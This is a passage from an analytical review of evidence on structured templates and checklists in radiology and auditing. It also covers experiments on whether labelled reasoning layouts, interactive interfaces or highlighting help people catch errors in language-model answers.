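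The correlations between the two scores support this reading. Completeness and "accuracy" had a correlation of 0.85 across all reports, but only 0.02 among the free-text reports and 0.30 among the structured ones. The high overall figure therefore comes mostly from the gap between the two groups, and within each format completeness was at most weakly related to "accuracy".

Other studies use a supervisor's corrections as a measure of error. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) compared residents' drafts of 78,625 reports at University Hospital Basel with the versions their supervisors signed. In the description of the findings, supervisors changed an average of 0.2 words in the two sections of the department that used templates and 2.0 words in the sections that wrote prose. All sections wrote the final summary in prose,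 and the number of changes to it did not differ in the same way. This makes it less likely that the sections with templates simply had more lenient supervisors.

The number of corrected words is still a poor measure of diagnostic quality. Some of the Basel templates came with normal findings already filled in, so residents dictated fewer words that they could get wrong. The sections that reported in prose also included neuroradiology, where supervisors edited far more than anywhere else. The four words supervisors changed most often were "left", "right", "one" and "none", and the last two differ by one letter in German. The figures show only that these mistakes made up a similar share of all changes with and without templates, though Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that templates did not affect them. Supervisors added "none" to the findings in about one in 114 body-imaging reports, which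 used templates, and about one in 22 neuroradiology reports, which did not.

Radiology Business, a trade publication, describes a similar result from the Mayo Clinic, where supervisors revised residents' reports on scans of head and neck arteries half as often once the residents used a template. A revision can correct a missed aneurysm or a clumsy sentence, so this figure also doesn't measure how many diagnoses improved.

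### Whether radiologists miss fewer findings

Results are less favourable when researchers compare reports with an established diagnosis. Only one of the 63 studies reviewed in *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) met the review's highest standard of evidence, which is reserved for randomised trials. *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2009) was that study.

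In that study, 34 residents dictated free-text reports on the same 25 brain scans of patients with suspected stroke. Four months later, they reported on the scans again. Sixteen dictated as before, and 18 used software in which they built sentences by pointing and clicking. A neuroradiologist graded the reports against expert consensus and diagnoses confirmed, where appropriate, by follow-up examinations or tissue samples.

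| Score | Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Accuracy | Dictation, then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Completeness | Dictation both times | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Completeness | Dictation, then menus | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The residents who went on dictating improved a little, perhaps because they had gained experience or remembered some of the cases. Relative to them, using the menu software lowered accuracy by about 4 points and completeness by about 18. The drop in completeness is more surprising, because structured reports are supposed to ensure completeness. The residents complained most often that the software constrained what they could report and took too much time.

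Checklists gave mixed results even across studies by much the same team. In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach*, Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012) introduced a checklist for facial CT scans at two training programmes and counted the important findings that supervisors had to add. At the first programme, which required the checklist, residents used it for 85% of scans. The share of scans with a missed finding rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. At the second, where residents used it for only 3% of scans, the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, which could be due to chance.

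The checklist may not have caused the whole rise in the miss rate at the first programme, because the rate also rose somewhat at the second, where almost nobody used the checklist. The rise at the first programme was 7 points larger, but with this number of scans that difference is not statistically significant. Harm from the checklist is still plausible, because half of the 18 residents in the accompanying survey said it hindered their search.

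In 2014, three members of that team, Lin, Powell and Kagetsu, published a study of a similar checklist for CT scans of the neck. According to Nobel and colleagues' summary, residents missed significantly fewer findings other than fractures with the checklist, but the number of missed fractures did not change. Doctors order a neck scan after an accident mainly to look for fractures, so the residents would have looked for those without a list, but they might have forgotten to check for other findings.

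Several other studies found little effect on accuracy in either direction:

- **Bowel inflammation.** Nobel and colleagues list a 2017 study by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues in which a template improved the reporting of key features on CT scans but had minimal impact on accuracy.
- **Spinal emergencies.** According to Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times*, templates for MRI scans shortened the wait for a first report from 54 to 47 minutes. Residents detected compression of the spinal cord as often as before.
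- **Cancer scans.** Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Errors in oncology CT*, analysed 134 reports with errors from an Australian practice and found no significant link between errors and the use of templates.

The Australian result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 134 reports, 92 (69%) followed a template, but the database contains only reports with errors, so we can't compare that figure with how often radiologists used templates in reports without errors. The database is more useful for showing what kinds of errors radiologists made. In 96% of cases, the radiologist missed something rather than misinterpreting it. Two thirds of the missed lesions were in places where that cancer typically spreads, and Gormly and colleagues judged 65% of the missed lymph nodes easy to see. Misses in lymph nodes and lungs made up a larger share of the errors in reports without a template, which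 would fit the idea that a list helps, but the numbers are small.

A radiologist can miss a finding even when the template has a field for it. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018), an expert filled in a template for patients with newly discovered brain tumours. These structured reports covered the required items far better than the routine free-text reports, which left out up to 85% of the expected mentions of a single item. But the structured reports omitted a second, benign tumour, an aneurysm and a small stroke, although the template had fields for tumours, blood vessels and the type of signal that a fresh stroke produces. A surgeon reading those fields would have seen a negative entry or nothing alarming, whereas a prose report might have left room for doubt.

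### When AI fills in the template

An employee who approves expense decisions a model has already entered is much like a radiologist who receives a template with the AI's findings in it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at University Hospital Aachen. Eight readers reported on the same 35 chest X-rays of intensive-care patients three times, at least two weeks apart. They first typed free text, then filled in a template with drop-down lists, and finally checked a template that an AI system had filled in. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

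Four of the readers were novices, two of them medical students. The other four were residents with two to four years of experience. The template covered five conditions, three of them separately for the left and right side, and most had grades running from "none" through "questionable", "mild" and "moderate" to "severe". Khoobi and colleagues compared the reports with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using weighted kappa:

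```
weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two grades.
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Entering "none" for a severe condition is four grades off and counts 16 times as much as being one grade off.

Overall, kappa was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the template and 0.71 with the AI's entries. The average time per image fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then to 25. The two groups of readers differed considerably:

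| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | | | |
| Weighted kappa | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Specificity | 71% | 57% | 76% |
| Seconds per report | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Seconds with eyes fixed on the image | 28 | 17 | 9 |
| **More experienced readers** | | | |
| Weighted kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 84% | 88% |
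| Specificity | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| Seconds per report | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Seconds with eyes fixed on the image | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Sensitivity is the share of present findings that the readers reported, and specificity is the share of absent findings that they marked as absent. The novices' kappa was unchanged with the template, although the number of findings they missed fell from 78 to 37 and the number they reported that were not there rose from 196 to 291. The list of conditions may have led them to look for something to enter on each line. The template also included the grade "questionable", and if Khoobi and colleagues counted that as a positive finding, some of the false alarms only expressed doubt. Such entries lower weighted kappa only slightly because "questionable" is close to "none".

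The AI's entries helped the novices most and brought them level with the more experienced readers. But the AI alone scored 0.81, higher than the average for readers who checked its entries, so on balance the readers' changes made the reports worse. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight said afterwards that they had little trust in it.

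These results do not show that the readers were unnecessary. The AI had learned from the hospital's own structured reports, which used the same conditions and grades, and this may have helped it match the experts' grading. Neither the AI nor the study's template had a category for a collapsed lung or a broken rib, so readers got no credit for spotting one. The template the hospital uses in practice does include them. Khoobi and colleagues also do not break down the results by whether the AI's entry was right. It is therefore unknown how often readers caught the AI's errors, which is what matters most to anyone reviewing a model's output.

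Eye tracking showed that, with the AI's entries in place, the novices looked at the image for less than a third as long as when they wrote free text. The readers also paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to anything outside the lungs and heart, which the template did not cover. The shorter look did no measurable harm on these 35 images, because the AI was usually right. It could do harm with a weaker AI, or with a patient whose problem is not on the template.

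All the readers did the sessions in the same order, so practice with the images may have contributed to the later results. Khoobi and colleagues think this unlikely, since accuracy did not rise between the first two sessions. The time saved also depends on how free text is entered. These readers typed it, with shortcuts for common phrases, while radiologists in many hospitals dictate. Khoobi and colleagues cite a pilot study of five brain scans in which radiologists dictated the free text, and the template made reporting slower and drew their eyes away from the image.

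### Why the results differ

Nobel and colleagues found no study that compared one kind of structured report with another. Explanations for the conflicting results therefore rely on comparisons across hospitals, tasks and decades, though some fit the evidence better than others.

The software is the most likely reason for Johnson and colleagues' poor results. The Bern and Aachen templates showed all the items at once. In a menu system, an item may appear only after the user opens the right branch, so the user may not see an empty line where it is missing. Each additional detail also takes several clicks, which gives a busy resident a reason to leave it out. Lack of practice could have made the results worse. The Aachen template was already in clinical use at the hospital, and Schaad and colleagues excluded the first months, whereas 11 of the 18 residents surveyed by Powell and colleagues said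 the transition to the checklist was difficult.

Default values can make a structured report look complete when the reader has skipped fields. In the Aachen template, every field began as "none" or "normal". If a reader forgot a field, the report recorded the condition as absent, and nobody could distinguish this from a real negative finding. The expense schema would have the same flaw if "open_questions" defaulted to "none". With defaults, a report is 100% complete before anyone has looked at the image. It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. The more experienced Aachen readers missed 70 findings with the template and 59 without, a difference too small to mean much, and the novices missed fewer with the template. Nobel and colleagues also list a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues in which prefilled templates alone did not change the error rate.

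Experience matters because experienced readers already know more of the list. When given a template, the Aachen novices changed what they reported and where they looked, but the more experienced readers hardly did. A beginner with no settled way of searching an image can follow the template's order, while a template may add nothing for someone with a routine, or may get in the way. But inexperience does not ensure a benefit, since the residents who missed more with the face checklist were also in training.

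Several of these results depend on whether the template lists the findings that people tend to miss. The neck checklist reduced the misses that residents were prone to but made no difference for fractures. In Bern, optional remarks became rarer, and in Aachen, readers paid less attention to regions without a field. Templates meant to prevent errors would therefore benefit from starting with a record of past errors, such as the Australian database, as well as a list of what a good report usually contains. Adding fields may not be enough, since findings were missed in the brain tumour reports even though the template had fields for them.

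Nobel and colleagues raise the more basic problem that most hospitals changed two things at once. Experts usually agreed on what a report should contain before a hospital introduced a template, so radiologists received a new list of items together with a new format. The list might have had the same effect without the format. Fan's detailed prose prompt addressed the same problem for language models.

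Two medical studies come close to such a control. In Aachen, Khoobi and colleagues told the readers which conditions to cover in their free text, and accuracy was about the same as with the template. In Bern, the pathologists' old dictation text had already made their prose reports on colon cancer nearly complete for the items it listed. Both results suggest that much of the benefit comes from deciding in advance what a report must contain. A company could try this with its expense claims by giving the model a list of required items and letting it answer in prose, although missing items would then be harder to detect with a program.

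## What checklists do in auditing

Nobody is trying to hide the conditions that medical templates cover. Auditors fill in similar forms, but the people who supply their evidence sometimes want to mislead them.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Auditors use several kinds of checklist. An internal control questionnaire asks about the procedures that should prevent mistakes and theft, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and make it. A disclosure checklist asks whether the accounts contain every item that the accounting rules require. A red-flag questionnaire lists warning signs of fraud. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* includes one with 19 signs, among them heavy debt, unusually rapid growth and high turnover among senior managers. The auditor ticks "yes" or "no" for each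 sign.

Fraud differs from ordinary error because the person committing it tries to look normal on the items the auditor will check. A clerk's mistakes don't depend on where the auditor looks, so a list of the places where clerks often make them should catch a fair share. A manager who invents sales can invent the invoices too, and a standard list makes it easier to predict what else the auditor will check. An employee who ate alone and knows about the 60-euro limit could ask the restaurant to put two covers on the receipt, and every field of the expense schema would then look right. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 doctoral dissertation, attributes the difficulty of fraud work to the need to think strategically. Eining et al. (1997) point out in *Reliance on Decision Aids* that few auditors have had much practice at it. Researchers therefore suggested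 giving them decision aids.

Checklists also serve as proof that an auditor did the work. In a 2010 European Commission consultation, business people complained that auditors were concentrating on checklists to satisfy inspectors, and that audits were becoming a check of compliance with accounting rules. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites these complaints as a reason for testing how checklists affect an auditor's judgment.

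### Where a list of questions helped

Questionnaires seem to help auditors find weaknesses in a company's controls. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, had 73 auditors document a company's controls, either by completing a questionnaire or by writing a narrative. Those who used the questionnaire correctly identified more design weaknesses, though how much it helped depended on their experience. Bierstaker and Thibodeau think the questions remind auditors of what they already know. The task also suits a list because whoever writes the questionnaire can anticipate such weaknesses. If one person can both approve and make payments, for example, that is a weakness even if nobody has exploited it.

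A list's arrangement can matter as well as its contents. In *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) found that experienced auditors organise their knowledge of errors mainly by audit objective, such as checking whether recorded sales took place. Many audit tasks instead follow transaction cycles, such as sales or purchases. This mismatch may keep auditors from drawing on their experience when they estimate how likely an error is. In 1996, the same three researchers tested a checklist that helped auditors retrieve what they knew, and van Rinsum and colleagues report that it improved the auditors' probability estimates.

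Both results concern people who fill in a form themselves. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) compared audit seniors (staff a few years into the job) who completed a control questionnaire with seniors who reviewed one completed by someone else. Those who completed it remembered significantly more of the company's strengths and weaknesses, and their ratings of the company's control risk were comparable to those of managers in the same firm. An employee who checks a form filled in by a model is in the same position as the seniors who only reviewed, and so may miss some of the benefit that auditors get from questionnaires.

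### Red-flag lists and actual fraud

In 1989, Pincus published the experiment that started the doubts about red-flag lists. According to Wood, auditors rated the risk of fraud at an honest company and a fraudulent one, some with a red-flag questionnaire and some without. The questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings of the honest company, but auditors who used it rated the fraudulent company as less risky than those who didn't. As far as two cases can show, the questionnaire made auditors worse at telling the companies apart. If it had simply made them less worried overall, both ratings should have fallen.

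In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) asked 69 auditors to rate the risk of fraud and then plan the audit for a real company that had faced enforcement action for fraud by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one, which was the wrong direction for a company that had committed fraud. The experiment didn't include an honest company, so it can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones or lowered their ratings in general.

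Some of the auditors also received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures. They designed less effective plans for dealing with the fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more willing to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers auditors' risk ratings could therefore make them less likely to consult one.

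Noticing a warning sign does not ensure a good response, with or without a checklist. Bauer, Hillison and colleagues (2021), in *Revising Audit Plans to Address Fraud Risk*, start from earlier findings that auditors who identify signs of fraud still fail to revise their plans effectively. They suggest that auditors may know which evidence they need but fail to apply that knowledge when deciding for themselves.

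Other results are less damaging to checklists. Eining et al. compared unaided auditors with auditors who had a checklist, a statistical model that suggested a risk rating, or an expert system (a program designed to involve the user more). Van Rinsum and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that checklist users were no better than unaided auditors at distinguishing levels of fraud risk, but not that they were worse. The statistical model helped, and the expert system helped more. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) reports that groups with an aid that listed fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on it less. Groups may be better able to treat a list as a starting point, because their members can raise things it leaves out.

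### Dilution and narrowed attention

One explanation for the bad results is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones on a judgment. The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley identified it in 1981, and Hackenbrack found it among auditors in 1992. By the rules of probability, an irrelevant fact should have no influence at all:

```
odds of fraud afterwards = odds of fraud before × LR

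LR = (probability of the fact if there is fraud)
     / (probability of the fact if there is no fraud)
```

A company is about equally likely to cut a staff holiday whether or not it is committing fraud, so the likelihood ratio (LR) is 1 and the odds of fraud stay the same. But if an auditor judges by averaging, neutral facts like this one lower the overall rating. Three serious warning signs rated 8 out of 10 average 8, and adding three neutral facts rated 4 lowers the average to 6, although the company is no less suspicious.

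Wood argues that a red-flag list encourages this kind of habit by giving auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent firm. An auditor who compares the company with that picture counts every feature that doesn't match as reassuring, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. To test this, Wood gave 140 audit seniors a case about a textbook publisher. In the riskier version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales targets and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. Half the files also contained irrelevant facts, such as the cut holiday, a recycling scheme and a fall in property tax. The auditors rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher).

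| Company | Facts in the file | Rating with questionnaire | Rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Lower risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| Higher risk | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Higher risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of questionnaire users by an average of 0.63 points and raised those of unaided auditors by 0.15. Wood concludes that the questionnaire made dilution worse and impaired judgment. The first conclusion has some support, but the difference is significant only in a one-sided test. The difference also comes partly from the unaided auditors, who rated the riskier company higher when the file contained irrelevant facts, which dilution can't explain.

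The second conclusion is doubtful. With only relevant facts in the file, auditors using the questionnaire rated the riskier company almost a point higher than auditors without it did. With irrelevant facts added, the two groups nearly agreed. Questionnaire users also rated the two companies further apart, by 1.42 points with relevant facts only and 1.68 with both kinds, compared with 0.46 and 1.23 for the other auditors. Wood tested for dilution and didn't test this gap, and each group had only 15 to 20 auditors, so the questionnaire may not have helped. But these ratings don't reproduce the harm that Pincus found.

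An experiment on how auditors document their work provides better evidence that a form can dilute a judgment. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure* (2006), Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis gave 54 auditors 126 pieces of evidence about a company, based on a real one in which someone had misappropriated assets. One group had to record evidence that supported their assessment of the company's controls. A second had to record the important evidence on both sides. A third, the component group, had to do the same for each component of the controls. All of them then rated ten risk factors, four of them serious weaknesses, from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Finally, another 54 auditors, who were more senior, each reviewed one colleague's work.

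| | Supporting evidence | Both sides | Both sides, by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items recorded | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Favourable items among them | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

The component group produced by far the fullest record, including more unfavourable evidence than the other groups (about 18 items against 13). Yet they considered the weaknesses much less serious, and their ratings were further from those of three expert audit partners. Most of the company's controls looked sound, as is usual even at troubled companies, so a form covering every component produced mostly favourable evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the company's real strengths, so the other two formats had not simply made auditors harsher.

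The reviewers partly corrected for the format. They had the same evidence about the company as the preparers, and also saw the preparers' notes and ratings. Within the component group, reviewers with less experience of evaluating controls gave the weaknesses an average rating of 5.03, while those with more gave 3.79, close to the ratings in the other two groups. An earlier experiment with the same three formats also found that a memo's format can affect the reviewer's judgment as well as the preparer's (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno 2003, *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*). A reviewer of a model's output may lack the advantages that helped these reviewers, especially if they can read only the form.

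Pincus suspected a different cause, that list users consider fewer relevant cues than auditors who have to think of their own. A study of auditors thinking aloud gives this some indirect support. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding gave 20 auditors in Sydney a folder of 89 documents about a wine producer and asked them to find the significant risks. Auditors who reasoned more from a mental list of items to collect tended to look at fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50). These lists weren't on paper, and a correlation among 20 people doesn't show that lists narrow a search. Still, the Aachen radiologists had also paid less attention to regions for which their template had no field.

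The same form could cause both narrowed attention and dilution, even though one means the auditor considers too little and the other too much. It might lead the auditor to consider harmless items on the list and overlook telling ones that are not on it. An auditor using Wood's questionnaire who finds three serious warning signs also ticks "no" sixteen times, and may never write down a fourth sign that the list omits.

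### How a completed checklist affects other judgments

A checklist can work as intended and still influence judgments on matters it doesn't cover. Van Rinsum and colleagues tested this on 55 auditors, with an average of five years' experience, at two Dutch offices of a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read two cases about an invented company and rated its accounting from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). About half first completed a disclosure checklist for each case, taken from one that auditors use in practice.

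In the first case, the company bought a patent for 20 million euros. Sales have collapsed, and the patent could now be sold for 11 million after selling costs but is worth only 9 million to the company in use. Management uses the lower figure, although it used the sale value two years earlier, and so records a loss of 3 million instead of 1 million. The managers have already missed their bonus, and a larger loss this year will make later years' results look better. One of the fourteen questions on the checklist is whether the accounts state which of the two values the company used. The correct answer is "yes", because they do, but none of the questions covers whether the company should have used that value.

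The second case works in the opposite direction. A company struggling to meet the conditions of a bank loan counts 11.25 million euros of profit on a terminal it is still building. It relies on its original estimate of total cost, although it spent more than planned in each of the first two years. Van Rinsum and colleagues designed both accounting treatments to look aggressive without explicitly breaking a rule, and the accounts contained every relevant disclosure on the checklists.

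They also varied who had hired the auditor. In the Netherlands, this can be the managers who prepared the accounts or the supervisory board, whose audit committee is independent of those managers.

| Who hired the auditor | Case | Acceptability without checklist | Acceptability with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 |
| Management | Terminal | 3.69 | 6.57 |
| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 |
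| Audit committee | Terminal | 4.67 | 4.92 |

Averaged over both kinds of client, the checklist raised acceptance by 2.0 points in the patent case and 1.6 in the terminal case. The 2013 working paper concludes from this that auditors who use a disclosure checklist are more lenient towards aggressive accounting, and that the effect is stronger when management has hired them. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), concludes more narrowly that the checklist makes auditors more prone to favour the client, particularly when management appoints them.

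The narrower claim fits the figures better. Acceptance rose by about 3 points among auditors hired by management, but by only 0.8 and 0.3 points among those working for the audit committee. Almost all of the average effect therefore comes from the half of the sample hired by management. Without a checklist, these auditors were if anything stricter than the others, so working for management did not by itself make them lenient.

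Van Rinsum and colleagues propose that ticking boxes makes auditors less critical, and that a satisfactory checklist gives them a justification for the answer their client would like. Their questionnaire offers little direct support for the first idea. All four groups said afterwards that they had looked at the accounting critically, with no significant difference between them, though people may not notice when they become less critical. If the second idea is right and a complete set of disclosures reassures auditors, those who thought they had found gaps should have been less lenient. In the patent case, checklist users mistakenly marked about two items as missing on average, but their ratings showed no such pattern, although a sample of 27 checklist users could easily hide a weak one.

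The experiment has other limits. The cases had no single correct answer, so the experiment shows that the checklist influenced the auditors, but not that it led them into error. The auditors who did not use the checklist had no task between reading a case and rating it, and some other routine task might have had the same effect as the checklist. Each of the four groups had 13 to 15 members, all from one firm. Even so, the effect on auditors working for management was large, and it appeared both in the case that understated profit and in the one that risked overstating it.

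If the effect carries over to expense claims, an employee who has confirmed the amount, the rule and the receipt might become more willing to accept the decision. The results suggest this would be most likely when the employee already has a reason to approve, such as a queue of claims or an impatient colleague.

### Whether better checklists would solve the problem

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, reply that critics have generalised from badly designed checklists. Many of the criticisms concern generic checklists that auditors applied individually, combining the answers using their own judgment. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend adapting the checklist to the client and the task, and using a formal model to combine the answers.

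The experiment by Eining et al. supports the second recommendation, because auditors with a statistical model did better than those with a checklist. The model was a logit, which in its usual form gives each answer a weight and adds them up to estimate the odds of fraud. An irrelevant answer gets a weight near zero, so it can't dilute the others. Wood also suggests calculating the initial rating from the auditor's answers. Alternatively, Wood suggests that a senior fill in the list and a manager make the judgment, because earlier research found that irrelevant facts did not sway partners and experienced managers.

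Auditors also seem to look at the wrong things often. Shipman (2024), in *Study IDs best 'red flags' auditors can use to spot financial fraud*, reports an analysis in which the benchmarks auditors most commonly use to judge fraud risk were less effective at identifying fraud than some they use less. The popular benchmarks may be poor, or dishonest managers may know which comparisons to expect and adjust their figures to pass them. If managers are doing this, a better list would lose some of its value once it became standard.

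The reply is less convincing against the Dutch experiment. Its disclosure checklists came from professional practice, matched the accounts in each case and contained sensible questions. The auditors did not need to combine the answers into a rating. A better design would have to address what auditors infer from a completed list about matters it doesn't cover.

Auditors also use a checklist differently when they have to complete it. Most auditors in White and Harding's study ignored an optional 20-item checklist, and a few used it only for a final review. On average, the auditors found fewer than half of the seven significant risks. White and Harding also cite a 1997 experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Spilker in which auditors relied too heavily on a checklist even though they knew it was inaccurate. Auditors may ignore an optional checklist, but they may let a compulsory one replace their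 own search for risks.

*Fraud Risk Assessment* (Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues, 2022) summarises two experiments from 2018 that compared a traditional checklist with a fraud story, a one-page account of the key facts in an SEC enforcement case. Experienced auditors assessed risk better with the story, and it helped novices organise their knowledge more as experts do. One of the Big Four firms that took part changed its fraud training as a result. A story connects a manager's motive, the opportunity and the false entries, whereas a checklist presents each sign separately. But the story may also contain information that the checklist lacks, so its advantage may not come from the narrative form.

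A form can also prompt people to make such connections. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when they were prompted to link the red flags and unusual figures to what the company's managers were trying to achieve. According to van Rinsum and colleagues, Lowe and Reckers found in 2000 that an aid that made auditors consider the harm a favourable opinion could cause led them to demand a write-down of obsolete stock that the client opposed. A similar field in the expense schema would record what the employee must have done if the claim is false, and what evidence would reveal it.

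## Whether structured reasoning helps people catch a model's errors

Radiologists and auditors mostly use forms to record their own findings, but the employee who approves expense claims reads what a model has written. Since 2025, several experiments have put people in the employee's position. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, and most tasks were short mathematics problems. None of the experiments compared a JSON record with the same answer in prose. The closest ones compared plain step-by-step text with reasoning divided into labelled parts.

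A good experiment on whether a layout helps reviewers measures both the detection rate and false alarms, where a reviewer reports an error in a correct answer. The detection rate alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects every answer finds every error.

### Six layouts for the same problems

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 participants in university classes and showed them solutions that GPT-5 had written in six layouts. One layout gave a direct answer with little or no working, and another gave step-by-step reasoning. A majority-vote layout showed one of five attempts, with a score for how much the attempts agreed. In the other three, the model wrote a plan and carried it out, split the question into smaller ones, or applied a general template taken from earlier solutions.

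The problems were grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining several documents. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every layout, and inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the solutions. Each participant saw three problems, one for each part of the study (understanding, errors and trust), and saw each problem in all six layouts.

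| Layout | Noticed a change of approach | False alarms | Located the error | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 | 6% |
| Step by step | 58% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 | 22% |
| Majority vote | 45% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 | 0% |
| Plan first | 60% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 | 26% |
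| Smaller questions | 56% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 | 22% |
| Template | 64% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 | 14% |

Readers were best at catching errors in step-by-step text. Anyone who located the faulty step had also noticed an error, so the detection rate must have been at least as high as the share who located it. When the text began with a plan, only 57% of readers located the error. Having to check a plan against its execution may make errors harder to see, but the prompts also produced texts of different length and detail, which could explain some of the gap.

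The results for understanding were mixed. Plans and templates made it a little easier to notice where the reasoning changed direction. But participants who read a template agreed less about which step led to the answer (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than those who read step-by-step text (0.30). Lim and colleagues did not score these choices as right or wrong, so agreement is only a rough measure of understanding.

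Lim and colleagues report one average trust rating per layout, so we can't tell whether readers' trust was well calibrated, that is, whether they trusted sound reasoning more than flawed reasoning.

The samples are also small. Each false-alarm figure seems to come from about 25 judgments, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two false alarms and five. The gap between step-by-step text and plans in locating errors is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. The high detection rates may be inflated for every layout, though, because participants had already read five solutions to the same problem by the time they reached the last layout.

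### Structure, interactivity and highlighting

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that more elaborate formats did help. They had 125 undergraduates at two American universities each check ten solutions to grade-school problems, with four to seven steps apiece. Nine of the ten contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong operator, a missing step or an invented fact. Each student used one of four formats:

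| Format | Correct verdicts | Located the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People gave significantly more accurate verdicts and located errors significantly more accurately with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in the time people took. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, location and time, which looks like a copying error, but it gives separate figures for the comparisons between formats.

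Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. A format could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. The results for locating errors suggest that suspicion isn't the whole explanation, because a suspicious student still has to find the step with the error. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

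The experiment also provides less evidence about structure than the table suggests. The interactive text kept the reasoning as ordinary sentences but added a side panel with the problem and a summary of its key figures, a colour for each quantity, and buttons that reveal one step at a time. With these additions, correct verdicts rose by 7 points and correct location of the error by 13. Redrawing the reasoning as a graph came with a further 5 and 6 points, but the three interactive formats did not differ significantly in correct verdicts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the added features rather than the structure. The experiment can't show which feature matters, because all three formats shared most of them.

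Highlighting is the only feature that researchers have tested separately, and it made people worse at catching errors. *HoT* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a model mark the facts in the question and the matching facts in its answer. In an experiment, 63 students checked answers, half of which were wrong, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

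| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |
| Accepted a right answer | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 54.8% | 72.2% |

*HoT* estimates that highlighting would still improve verification in practice, because models are usually right. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, reviewers would, on these figures, judge about 815 correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would also accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy and speed would miss this increase and conclude that the highlights were a success.

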